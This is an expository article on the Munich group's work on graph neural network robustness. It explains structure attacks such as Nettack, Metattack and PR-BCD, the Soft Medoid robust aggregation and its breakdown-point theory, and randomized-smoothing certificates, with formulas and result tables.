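# Robust aggregation and large-scale attacks for graph neural networks: the work of Geisler, Zügner, Günnemann and colleagues

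## How false edges mislead a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graph data, such as people and their friendships, proteins and their interactions, or papers and their citations. It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The neighbours' features usually help the GNN make accurate predictions, but relying on them also means that an attacker can change the prediction for a node by adding a few false edges around it, without altering the node's own features.

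Two papers from the Technical University of Munich deal with this problem. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), by Simon Geisler, Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann, proposed Soft Medoid, a defence that replaces the usual averaging of neighbours with a statistic that resists outliers. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), by the same three with Tobias Schmidt, Hakan Şirin and Aleksandar Bojchevski, introduced attacks for graphs with millions of nodes, along with Soft Median, a defence that takes less computation than Soft Medoid.

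### Node classification and message passing

The task in both papers is node classification. In a citation network, for example, each node is a scientific paper, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and a node's features record which words the paper contains. Every paper belongs to one subject category, but only a few are labelled. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class. In Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, that is 140 labels, or about 5% of the nodes, and the model has to predict the rest. The edges help because papers mostly cite others in their own field, a tendency called homophily.

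Both Munich papers describe a GNN layer in the same way, as a message-passing step. The layer first turns each node's vector into a message, and then combines the messages that reach node $v$:

$$\mathbf{m}_u = \mathbf{h}_u^{(l-1)}\mathbf{W}^{(l)}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big\{(\hat{A}_{vu},\, \mathbf{m}_u) : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\cup\{v\}\big\}\Big)$$

- $\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)}$ is the vector, or embedding, that represents node $v$ after layer $l$. At layer 0 it is simply the node's input features.
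- $\mathcal{N}(v)\cup\{v\}$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours together with $v$ itself.
- $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training and applies to every node alike. Multiplying node $u$'s previous vector by it gives the message $\mathbf{m}_u$.
- $\hat{A}_{vu}$ is the weight of the edge between $v$ and $u$.
- AGGREGATE combines the weighted messages into one vector.
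- $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

The standard case is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, where AGGREGATE is a weighted sum. Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge exists and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, so that each node counts as its own neighbour, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the row sums of $\tilde{A}$. The edge weights are then

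$$\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \hat{A}_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\,\tilde{d}_u}} \text{ for each edge},$$

where $\tilde{d}_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one. If a paper has three neighbours and each of those also has three, all four inputs get a weight of 1/4 and the sum is an ordinary mean. When the degrees differ, the weights need not add up to 1, though people in the field usually say "mean" anyway. A GCN typically has two such layers, so a node's predicted class depends on everything within two steps of it. At the end a softmax function turns the last vector into class probabilities.

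### What an added edge does

An edge that an attacker attaches to $v$ adds one data point to the set that AGGREGATE receives. Geisler and colleagues started from this observation in 2020. Each input contributes to a sum or a mean in proportion to its size, so a single extreme input can move the result any distance. Nine values of 0 and one of 100 have a mean of 10, but changing the 100 to a million raises the mean to 100,000. In a GCN, the false edge also raises $v$'s degree, which shrinks the weights of the genuine neighbours. In the example above, a fourth neighbour cuts the weight of each of the original three from 0.25 to about 0.22.

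A real attacker has less freedom than this arithmetic allows, because a false neighbour must be an existing node with its existing features. The shift it causes is therefore finite. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat unlimited outliers as a worst case in their theory and test realistic ones in experiments. They expect a serious attacker to pick neighbours very unlike the target, and the distortion then accumulates from layer to layer.

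Geisler and colleagues illustrate the problem with one node in the last layer of a GCN. They took the false edges from Nettack, an attack on single nodes that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018). They then plotted the vectors entering the aggregation in two dimensions, with 17, 29 and 50 changes to the graph. The false neighbours formed a tight cluster away from the genuine ones. With only about 25% outliers among the inputs, the output left the convex hull of the clean points, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. No weighted mean of the genuine neighbours could have landed there. This single example supports their hypothesis that fragile aggregation contributes to the fragility of GNNs, but experiments are needed to show how much it contributes.

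Geisler and colleagues found that adding a few false edges, which bring outliers into a node's neighborhood, does more harm than deleting the same number of good edges.

### The threat model

In 2021 Geisler and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as an optimisation:

$$\max_{A'\ \text{with}\ \|A'-A\|_0 \,\le\, \Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(A', X)\right)$$

The attacker replaces the adjacency matrix $A$ with an altered one, $A'$. The budget $\Delta$ caps $\|A'-A\|_0$, the number of entries in which the two matrices differ. This is a structure attack because it leaves the node features $X$ unchanged; a feature attack would alter $X$. The GNN $f_\theta$ has trained parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as its predictions get worse.

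Because $\theta$ stays fixed, this is a test-time attack, known as evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that evasion is unrealistic for node classification, since the usual model trains on the same graph whose nodes it then classifies, and its owner would have to retrain it after any change. Poisoning is also harder to compute, because the attacker must anticipate how the changes will affect training. The two Munich papers include some poisoning experiments, but most of their evidence concerns test-time attacks.

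A local attack targets one node. Its budget is usually a fraction ε of that node's edges, so at ε = 0.25 the attacker may change five edges of a node that has 20. A global attack tries to lower accuracy across the graph with one shared budget, a fraction ε of all edges, so the attacker has to choose which nodes to target. The usual measure of damage is adversarial accuracy, the share of nodes that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, which practical attacks only approximate.

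The 2021 paper assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the graph, the labels and the model. Few real attackers know this much, but Geisler and colleagues justify the assumption because it helps defenders learn how a model behaves under worst-case noise and whether a defence works.

It matters a great deal which model the attacker uses to compute the false edges. In a transfer attack, researchers compute them on one model, typically an undefended GCN, and then feed the altered graph to another. Geisler and colleagues did this in 2020 so that every model would face the same changed edges and none could look robust merely by hiding the gradients an attacker would follow. An adaptive attack is computed directly against the defended model, which makes it a harder test. In their 2021 paper, Geisler and colleagues warned that transfer attacks can give a false impression of robustness, but the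 global attacks in their main comparison are still transfer attacks, with adaptive ones in separate experiments.

### Personalised PageRank, GDC and PPRGo

A statistic can resist outliers only when there are enough inputs to distinguish them from the rest. Many nodes have too few neighbours for this. The average is 5.7 in Cora ML and 3.5 in Citeseer, both citation networks. Both defences therefore use personalised PageRank to give each node a wider neighbourhood.

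Picture a walker who starts at node $i$. At each step the walker jumps back to $i$ with probability α, the teleport probability, and otherwise moves on to a random neighbour. The personalised PageRank score of node $j$, as seen from $i$, is the share of time the walker spends at $j$ in the long run. Row $i$ of the matrix

$$\Pi = \alpha\left(I - (1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\right)^{-1}$$

holds all of $i$'s scores, with $D$ the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Walks of $k$ steps enter with weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. For α = 0.15, the value in most of the experiments, that is 0.15 for the starting node, about 0.13 for one step and 0.11 for two. A larger α keeps the walker close to home.

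Graph diffusion convolution, or GDC, uses these scores to build a new graph. In *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning*, Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019) keep the $k$ largest scores for each node, rescale them, and run an ordinary GNN on the resulting weighted edges instead of the original ones. In the Cora ML and Citeseer experiments $k$ was 64, so a paper with three citations could draw on dozens of others. Klicpera and colleagues compare the effect to a Gaussian filter that smooths noise out of an image, and say GDC's main limitation is that it assumes homophily. GDC is a preprocessing step and a poor defence on its own, because a false edge still opens a path for the walker. Geisler and colleagues found in 2020 that GDC without a robust aggregation improved robustness only a little.

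PPRGo is a GNN for very large graphs. In an ordinary GNN, each further layer requires the neighbours of all the nodes gathered so far, and the set can grow exponentially. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks with Approximate PageRank*, avoid this by separating the two jobs of a layer. A neural network first turns each node's own features into a vector $H_j$, with no reference to the graph. The model then aggregates once:

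$$z_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}^k(i)} \pi(i)_j\, H_j\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}^k(i)$ holds the $k$ nodes with the highest scores for $i$, and $\pi(i)_j$ is an approximate score that the system computes before training. On a graph of 12.4 million nodes, preprocessing, training and prediction together took under two minutes on one machine. The design also helps a defender, who has only one aggregation to protect.

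### Attacks and defences before 2020

Nettack was the first attack on GNNs for node classification, according to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018). Zügner and colleagues distinguished direct attacks, which change the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which change only nodes around it. Nettack can alter both edges and features. It uses a simplified, linear version of a GCN, which makes the effect of each candidate change quick to calculate, and repeatedly makes the best change it finds until the budget runs out. To keep the changes from being noticed, Zügner and colleagues also required the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of node degrees and similar combinations of features. When Geisler and colleagues ran Nettack at test time against an ordinary GCN, the attack failed on only 18% of its targets in Cora ML and 3% in Citeseer. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network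 Benchmarks* (2026) still includes it.

A year later, Zügner and Günnemann presented the first global attack, a poisoning attack called Metattack, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter to learn, as *DeepInsight* (2021) describes it. The attacker differentiates through the training procedure to see how each possible edge would affect the trained model, changes the edge with the largest effect, and repeats. In the 2020 experiments, it lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora ML from about 82% to 56% by changing a tenth of the edges, and to 38% by changing a quarter.

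Three defences were the main points of comparison when Soft Medoid appeared:

- SVD GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the broad pattern of connections and drops fine detail, where its designers expected false edges to show up. The result is generally a dense matrix, so memory grows with the square of the number of nodes.
- Jaccard GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features hardly overlap. For papers, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either, and the experiments used a cut-off of 0.01.
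- RGCN represents nodes by Gaussian distributions in place of single vectors, so that the variance can absorb some of the adversarial change.

Geisler and colleagues objected that SVD GCN and Jaccard GCN each rely on the characteristics of particular attacks. An attacker who knows the Jaccard cut-off, for instance, can choose false neighbours that share a few words with the target.

Almost all of this work used small graphs. PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 nodes, was considered large because the usual attacks stored a value for every possible edge. One exception came in 2018, when Dai and colleagues attacked a network of financial transactions with 2.5 million nodes, but each attack targeted a single node and deleted a single edge.

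The 2020 experiments on Soft Medoid stayed within this range, with Cora ML, Citeseer and PubMed. The 2021 paper added three graphs from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of datasets:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,810 | 15,962 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 7,336 | 3.5 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 88,648 | 4.5 |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 6.9 |
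| Products | 2,449,029 | 123,718,280 | 50.5 |
| Papers 100M | 111,059,956 | 1,615,685,872 | 14.5 |

The first three counts cover only the largest connected part of each graph. Citeseer as a whole has about 3,300 nodes. The authors ran global attacks on graphs as large as Products. On Papers 100M, which is more than 5,000 times the size of PubMed, they ran only local attacks.

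## Soft Medoid: an average that resists outliers

Statisticians often replace the mean with the median when some data may be false. The median of 0, 1 and 100 is 1, and it stays at 1 however large the last number grows. A GNN combines vectors, which have no natural order, so it needs a version of the median for many dimensions. This version must be differentiable, because the network learns through gradients, and fast, because the GNN computes it for every node in every layer. Geisler and colleagues tried several estimators from robust statistics. Some were too slow, and those for high-dimensional data let many false neighbours influence the result, perhaps because each node has so few neighbours.

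### From the medoid to the Soft Medoid

They settled on the medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$t_{\mathrm{Medoid}}(X) = \arg\min_{y \in X} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y \rVert$$

The medoid is always one of the inputs, so it discards everything the other neighbours could contribute, and only the chosen input passes a gradient back during training. The Soft Medoid turns this choice into a weighted mean of all the inputs:

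$$t_{\mathrm{SM}}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_{q}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)}$$

The weights $s_i$ come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. A central point has a small total distance to the others and gets a large weight, while a remote point gets a weight close to zero. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. As $T$ approaches 0, the most central point gets all the weight and the result is the medoid. As $T$ approaches infinity, every exponent approaches 0, so the weights become equal and the result is the mean.

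Edges in a GNN carry weights of their own, which enter the formula in two places. If $a_j$ is the weight of the edge to neighbour $j$, then

$$s_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} a_j\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right), \qquad t_{\mathrm{WSM}}(X, a) = c\sum_i s_i a_i x_i, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j s_j a_j}.$$

The edge weights inside the exponent give neighbours with heavier edges more influence on which points count as central. The edge weights outside it scale each neighbour's contribution, as in an ordinary GCN. The factor $c$ restores the original total weight, so the formula gives exactly the GCN's weighted sum at infinite $T$. The rest of the network is unchanged.

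Computing the Soft Medoid requires the distance between every pair of inputs. The best-connected node in Cora ML has 246 neighbours, which makes more than 30,000 pairs. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep only the $k$ inputs with the heaviest edges. Setting $k$ = 64 reduces this to about 2,000 pairs, and the total computation time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The computation time still grows with the square of $k$, which later led the group to develop Soft Median. On the diffused Cora ML graph, one training epoch took 211 milliseconds with the Soft Medoid, compared with 7 for a GCN, 121 for SVD GCN and 148 for Jaccard GCN.

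### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For $n$ inputs, of which the attacker replaces $m$ to turn $X$ into $\tilde{X}$, it is

$$\epsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1\le m\le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde{X}}\lVert t(X) - t(\tilde{X})\rVert = \infty\right\}.$$

One input is enough to break a mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. Geisler and colleagues proved that an attacker must control half of the inputs, rounded up, to break the Soft Medoid. This is the best possible value for an estimator of this kind, because once half of the inputs are false, there is no way to tell from the data which half is genuine.

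A simplified case gives the idea of the proof. Put all $n_c$ clean points at the origin and all $n_p$ false ones together at distance $p$. Each clean point then has a total distance of $n_p\,p$ to the others, and each false point has $n_c\,p$. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{s_{\text{false}}}{s_{\text{clean}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(n_c - n_p)\,p}{T}\right).$$

As long as clean points are in the majority, moving the false points further away shrinks their weight exponentially while their size grows only linearly, so their contribution, the product of the two, tends to zero. When there are as many false points as clean ones, the ratio of their weights is 1, and the result lies at $p/2$, which grows without limit as the false points move away.

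The full proof allows the clean points to lie anywhere. It also shows that an approximation to the medoid keeps the same breakdown point if its output grows more slowly than $p$. The Soft Medoid meets that condition at every finite temperature, so its breakdown point is the same at $T = 50$ as at $T = 0.2$. With edge weights, the guarantee holds as long as the false neighbours carry less total weight than the clean ones.

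The breakdown point is the share of false data at which the error can become infinite. The maxbias curve gives the largest possible error at each smaller share. Geisler and colleagues proved that this error is finite but did not derive a formula for it.

They simulated it instead, with 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and all the false points in one place. When the false points lay 1,000 units away, high temperatures did even better than the medoid, because the Soft Medoid then averaged the clean points. When they lay only 10 units away, high temperatures could give a larger error if many of the points were false.

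### A worked example

The following example uses the formula with $T$ = 1, equal edge weights and single numbers as points. The clean points are 0, 1 and 2.

| Added points | Soft Medoid | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One at 100 | about 1.4 | 25.75 |
| Three at 100 | about 73 | 50.5 |
| Two at 3 | about 2.16 | 1.8 |

With one false point at 100, the total distances of 0, 1, 2 and 100 are 103, 101, 101 and 297. The false point's weight is $e^{196}$ times smaller than that of 1, so it contributes practically nothing directly. It still moves the result from 1 to 1.4, because adding it gives 2 the same total distance as 1, and therefore the same weight.

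Three false points make up half of the data, which is the breakdown point. Each has a total distance of 297, the same as the clean point 2 and less than the other two clean points. The three false points together get almost three quarters of the weight, so the Soft Medoid does worse than the mean.

The two points at 3 are only two fifths of the data, so the theorem applies. Yet they move the Soft Medoid 1.16 from its clean value, more than the 0.8 they move the mean. The total distances are 9, 6 and 5 for the clean points and 6 for each false one, so the Soft Medoid lands near 2, and each false point gets the same weight as the clean point at 1. Two points at 100 would have moved the result only to about 1.71, so an attacker can do more damage by staying close to the clean data.

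### The reviewers' objection

The same issue came up when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the paper in 2020. The area chair agreed with a reviewer that the theory does not prove adversarial robustness. It shows only that an attacker cannot easily push the result to infinity, whereas a proof of robustness would have to show that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the result. Another reviewer pointed out that an attacker rarely needs to move the result arbitrarily far. The area chair still thought the paper had enough novelty and empirical value, and asked the authors to address the concern.

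In the published paper, Geisler and colleagues describe the breakdown point as a widely used proxy for robustness that covers the worst case, and they supplement it with experiments on bounded attacks. They add that false points close to the clean data cannot cause a very large error. This is true of the example above, but its shift of 1.16 is still enough to change a prediction if a class boundary lies within that distance. The objection to the theorem therefore stands, and the evidence for the defence comes from the experiments. A year later, Geisler and colleagues wrote of Soft Median that the best breakdown point "does not prove adversarial robustness".

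*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) examines how the error builds up below the breakdown point. Hou and colleagues group the Soft Medoid with estimators that minimise a sum of distances, whereas the mean minimises a sum of squared distances. In a simulation with clean points around the origin and outliers around (8, 8), an estimator of this type resisted the outliers much better than the mean did, but its estimate still moved away from the true centre as the share of outliers grew. They argue that each false edge adds some bias, which accumulates as the attacker's budget increases.

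The Soft Medoid had a clear but limited advantage when real graphs were attacked. Geisler and colleagues used PGD, a global attack that chooses edges by following gradients, to change a quarter of Cora ML's edges. Accuracy fell from about 81% to 61% for a GCN, and from 76% to 66% for the Soft Medoid with GDC at $T$ = 0.2. Nettack failed on 62% of its Cora ML targets against the Soft Medoid, 61% against SVD GCN and 18% against the GCN. When Metattack, which poisons the training graph, changed a quarter of the edges, SVD GCN was slightly more accurate than the Soft Medoid, at 50% compared with 47%.

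The PGD edges came from an attack on another model. A reviewer asked for an attack designed for the new aggregation, because an attacker could exploit the fact that nearby outliers do more harm. The 2020 paper contains no such attack. Its main evidence comes from certificates, which do not depend on any particular attack.

### Randomized smoothing

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. Geisler and colleagues obtained their certificates by randomized smoothing, using a version for sparse data that Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann introduced in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020).

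The method starts with a trained GNN, the base classifier, and makes many random copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes every existing edge with one probability and adds every missing edge with another, much smaller one. The base classifier labels the node in each copy, and the smoothed classifier predicts the label that wins the majority vote. The two probabilities have to differ because graphs are sparse. Flipping every entry of Cora ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random edges, when the average node has six.

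The guarantee works because the original graph and an attacked one differ in only a few entries, so the noise can turn both into the same random copy. The certificate uses the vote on the original graph to calculate the lowest share of the vote that the same class could receive on the attacked graph, whatever the base classifier is. If that share is above one half, the attack cannot change the prediction.

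Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds each missing edge with probability 0.001. In the two-class form of the formula that Bojchevski and colleagues give, certifying a node against one deleted edge requires about 80% of the vote, while certifying it against one added edge requires more than 99.9%. The thresholds differ because the noise removes any particular edge in 40% of the copies but adds any particular missing edge in only one in a thousand, so the vote contains far less evidence about graphs with an added edge. Bojchevski and colleagues also found added edges the hardest to certify. They attribute this to the graphs themselves, in which most nodes have so few neighbours that a few edges to another class can change their label.

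The certificate covers the majority vote but not a single run of the trained GNN on the graph as given. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a smoothed classifier can be robust only if its base classifier withstands small perturbations. The guarantee is also probabilistic. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million random copies for 99% confidence.

The certificate may also understate how robust a model is, because it uses only the votes and not how the GNN produces them. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) takes message passing into account. It randomly deletes edges and masks the features of whole nodes, so that messages from nodes the attacker controls often fail to arrive.

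### Certified results

To compare models with one number, Geisler and colleagues defined accumulated certifications. Let $R(r_a, r_d)$ be the share of nodes that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that the certificate protects against $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges. The score is the sum of these shares over all budgets, without the case of no attack:

$$AC = -R(0,0) + \sum_{r_a, r_d} R(r_a, r_d)$$

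When the attacker can only add edges, the score is the number of added edges that the certificate tolerates for an average node, with misclassified nodes counting as zero.

These are the results on Cora ML, with the accuracy of the base classifier on the clean graph:

| Model | Added and deleted edges | Added edges | Deleted edges | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 0.21 | 4.42 | 0.823 |
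| GDC | 1.98 | 0.20 | 4.33 | 0.835 |
| APPNP | 3.37 | 0.39 | 4.61 | 0.841 |
| SVD GCN | 0.84 | 0.08 | 2.39 | 0.772 |
| Jaccard GCN | 0.86 | 0.01 | 4.39 | 0.775 |
| RGCN | 1.46 | 0.12 | 3.99 | 0.793 |
| Soft Medoid GCN, T = 50 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 4.44 | 0.823 |
| Dimension-wise median with GDC | 2.38 | 0.32 | 4.61 | 0.801 |
| Medoid with GDC | 4.05 | 0.51 | 4.62 | 0.724 |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, T = 1 | 4.31 | 0.52 | 4.71 | 0.823 |
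| Soft Medoid with GDC, T = 0.5 | 5.07 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 0.795 |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, T = 0.2 | 5.60 | 0.66 | 4.91 | 0.770 |

For added edges, the score roughly triples, from 0.21 for a GCN to 0.66 for the Soft Medoid with GDC at $T$ = 0.2, while clean accuracy falls from 0.823 to 0.770. On Citeseer, the score rises by a factor of about 5.5, from 0.11 to 0.60, and clean accuracy falls only from 0.710 to 0.702. The guarantee still covers less than one false edge per node on average.

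Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the Soft Medoid more robust but less accurate. At $T$ = 1, it matches the GCN's accuracy on Cora ML and still scores 0.52 for robustness to added edges. Robustness peaks around $T$ = 0.2. Geisler and colleagues suspect that below this value the Soft Medoid ignores all but one of its inputs. The ordinary medoid, which always does this, has the lowest accuracy in the table.

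The gain depends on combining the robust aggregation with diffusion. Over added and deleted edges, GDC alone scores 1.98 and the Soft Medoid without diffusion 1.86, both close to the GCN's 1.84, while the combination reaches 5.60. The evidence that diffusion alone adds little is solid, since the two GDC models differ only in their aggregation. The evidence that the Soft Medoid alone adds little is weaker, because Geisler and colleagues report it without diffusion only at $T$ = 50, where it is nearly a plain mean, so its performance at a low temperature on the original edges is unknown. The result at $T$ = 50 also supports the reviewers' objection, since this model has the best possible breakdown point but scores almost the same as the GCN.

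The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. APPNP is a GNN that first makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions through the graph by personalised PageRank. It has no defence against attacks, but it scores 3.37 overall and 0.39 for added edges, and has the highest accuracy in the table. The best Soft Medoid model's scores are both about 1.7 times APPNP's. A different use of PageRank may therefore provide some of the Soft Medoid model's advantage over the GCN without robust aggregation.

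Later work also points to aggregation as a source of weakness. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) tests whether any permitted change can alter a prediction, and finds that networks that aggregate by a mean are more vulnerable than other types.

Diffusion matters most for nodes with few neighbours, which are common in real graphs. For a paper with a single citation link, the aggregation has only two inputs, the paper itself and its neighbour. If the edge weights are equal, two false edges are enough to reach the breakdown point. Even one false neighbour is hard to recognise as an outlier with only two genuine points for comparison. GDC widens the neighbourhood and adds more genuine points, but the protection still depends on genuine nodes carrying most of the weight. For low-degree nodes in Cora ML, Soft Medoid with GDC scored up to eight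 times as high as a GCN.

Geisler and colleagues found that their models with more protection against false edges were less robust than a GCN when the attacker changed features, such as the words in a paper. They also offer a configuration of the Soft Medoid that withstands feature attacks better.

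## Attacking graphs with millions of nodes

Memory limited earlier attacks to small graphs. A gradient-based attack needs a value for every entry of the adjacency matrix, which has $n^2$ entries for a graph with $n$ nodes. PubMed's matrix has 389 million entries, and an attack that stores them all needs about 20 GB. The arXiv matrix has 29 billion, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that a global attack on it with projected gradient descent (PGD) would need about 1 TB. Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), needs about 4 GB. The existing edges of arXiv fit into 23 MB, so PGD uses almost all of its memory on edges that the attacker will never add.

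### Which nodes to attack

A global attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy has no useful gradient because it changes only when a node's predicted class changes. The attacker therefore maximises a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Most earlier global attacks used cross-entropy, which for one node is $-\log p_{c^*}$, where $p_{c^*}$ is the probability the GNN gives the correct class $c^*$.

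Cross-entropy is a poor objective for an attacker when many nodes share one budget. If $z_{c^*}$ is the correct class's score before the softmax and $p_{c^*}$ is its probability after, lowering $z_{c^*}$ raises the cross-entropy at a rate of $1-p_{c^*}$. This rate is 0.9 for a node with $p_{c^*}=0.1$, 0.45 for one with 0.55 and 0.05 for one with 0.95. The attacker therefore raises the cross-entropy fastest at the first node, which the GNN probably already misclassifies. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget went to nodes that were already misclassified. In some runs the cross-entropy kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its original level.

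The Carlini-Wagner loss, another common choice, is $\min(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*},\,0)$. It stays at zero once a node is misclassified, so the attacker gains nothing from attacking that node further. But its slope is the same for every correctly classified node, however confident the prediction. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their predicted classes.

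Geisler and colleagues argue that a good loss should ignore misclassified nodes and favour correctly classified ones close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes have equal scores. If four nodes take 1, 2, 3 and 6 edge changes to misclassify, an attacker limited to six changes can misclassify the first three or only the last. A node's margin is the gap in probability between its correct class and the closest rival. They prove that attacking the correctly classified nodes with the smallest margins first is optimal if the attacked nodes do not influence one another and the number of edge changes needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. Real graphs meet these conditions only approximately, and come closest when the graph is large and the attacker's budget is small.

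They propose two losses:

- Masked cross-entropy averages the cross-entropy over the nodes that are still classified correctly.
- The tanh margin is $\tanh(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*})$. Its slope is 1 at the decision boundary and only 0.07 when the two scores differ by 2 in either direction.

The table gives the adversarial accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML at ε = 0.1. The GCN's clean accuracy is 0.827. The greedy attack changes one edge at a time, choosing the edge with the largest gradient.

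| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.736 | 0.720 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.641 | 0.736 |
| Tanh margin | 0.653 | 0.662 |

Masked cross-entropy doubles the damage of the greedy attack but makes PGD slightly weaker. PGD gives each possible edge a probability of being flipped, and lowers all the probabilities together when their sum exceeds the budget. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy no longer provides a gradient that keeps up the probabilities of the false edges around it, so they shrink until the node returns to its correct class, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin avoids this because it still has some gradient beyond the decision boundary, which pushes the node a safe distance into the wrong class. Geisler and colleagues therefore used masked cross-entropy for greedy attacks and the tanh margin for the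 others.

The tanh margin did not always keep its advantage over cross-entropy against defended models. When PGD's edge changes were computed on a GCN and transferred to the Soft Medoid with GDC, cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 0.748 and the tanh margin only to 0.759. The gap was wider for some other defended models at larger budgets. The main comparison of defences used the tanh margin for PGD and PR-BCD, so it did not always include the strongest transfer attack available.

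### PR-BCD step by step

PR-BCD builds on randomized block coordinate descent, an optimisation method that updates a random subset of the variables at a time. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random block of $b$ possible edges and give each a flip probability near zero. To flip an edge is to add it if it is missing and delete it if it exists.
2. Run the GNN with these probabilities as fractional changes. At a probability of 0.3, a missing edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge drops from 1 to 0.7.
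3. Take a gradient step that raises the probabilities of the flips that most increase the loss.
4. Project the probabilities back to the budget, so that they lie between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $\Delta$.
5. Keep the promising edges and replace those whose probability has fallen to zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is still in use, drop the edges with the lowest probabilities too, so that half of the block is new.
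6. Repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing edges and fine-tune the last block.
7. Draw the final edges. The attacker tries the $\Delta$ edges with the highest probabilities, then several random draws that flip each edge with its probability, and rejects any draw that exceeds the budget.

The projection subtracts the same number $\lambda$ from every probability and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

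$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(1,\max(0,\,p_i-\lambda)\big), \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = \Delta.$$

If the probabilities already fit the budget, $\lambda$ is zero. Suppose the budget is one edge and the probabilities after a gradient step are (0.9, 0.6, 0.3). Their sum is 1.8, so the projection subtracts about 0.27 from each and gives (0.63, 0.33, 0.03). The projection can also remove an edge from the block because the other edges have higher probabilities. For example, (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0), and a new edge replaces the third.

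The attack's memory grows with the block size $b$ rather than $n^2$, though the GNN also needs its own memory. Geisler and colleagues used a block of 10 million possible edges on both arXiv and Products, and ran 500 rounds, the last 100 for fine-tuning. Even if every edge in the block were new in each of the first 400 rounds, the attack would consider only 4 billion edges, about 28% of the possible undirected edges in arXiv and 0.13% of those in Products. It can still work because many different sets of false edges do similar damage. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but running more rounds could make up for a smaller block.

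The paper's main text gives a total time of less than two minutes for training a model on arXiv and attacking it. But an appendix, which also counts preprocessing and postprocessing, gives 1.55 seconds per round, or about 13 minutes for 500 rounds. On Products, the GNN itself was the bottleneck. Just training a three-layer GCN took nearly 30 GB, so fitting the attack on a 32 GB GPU required discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later.

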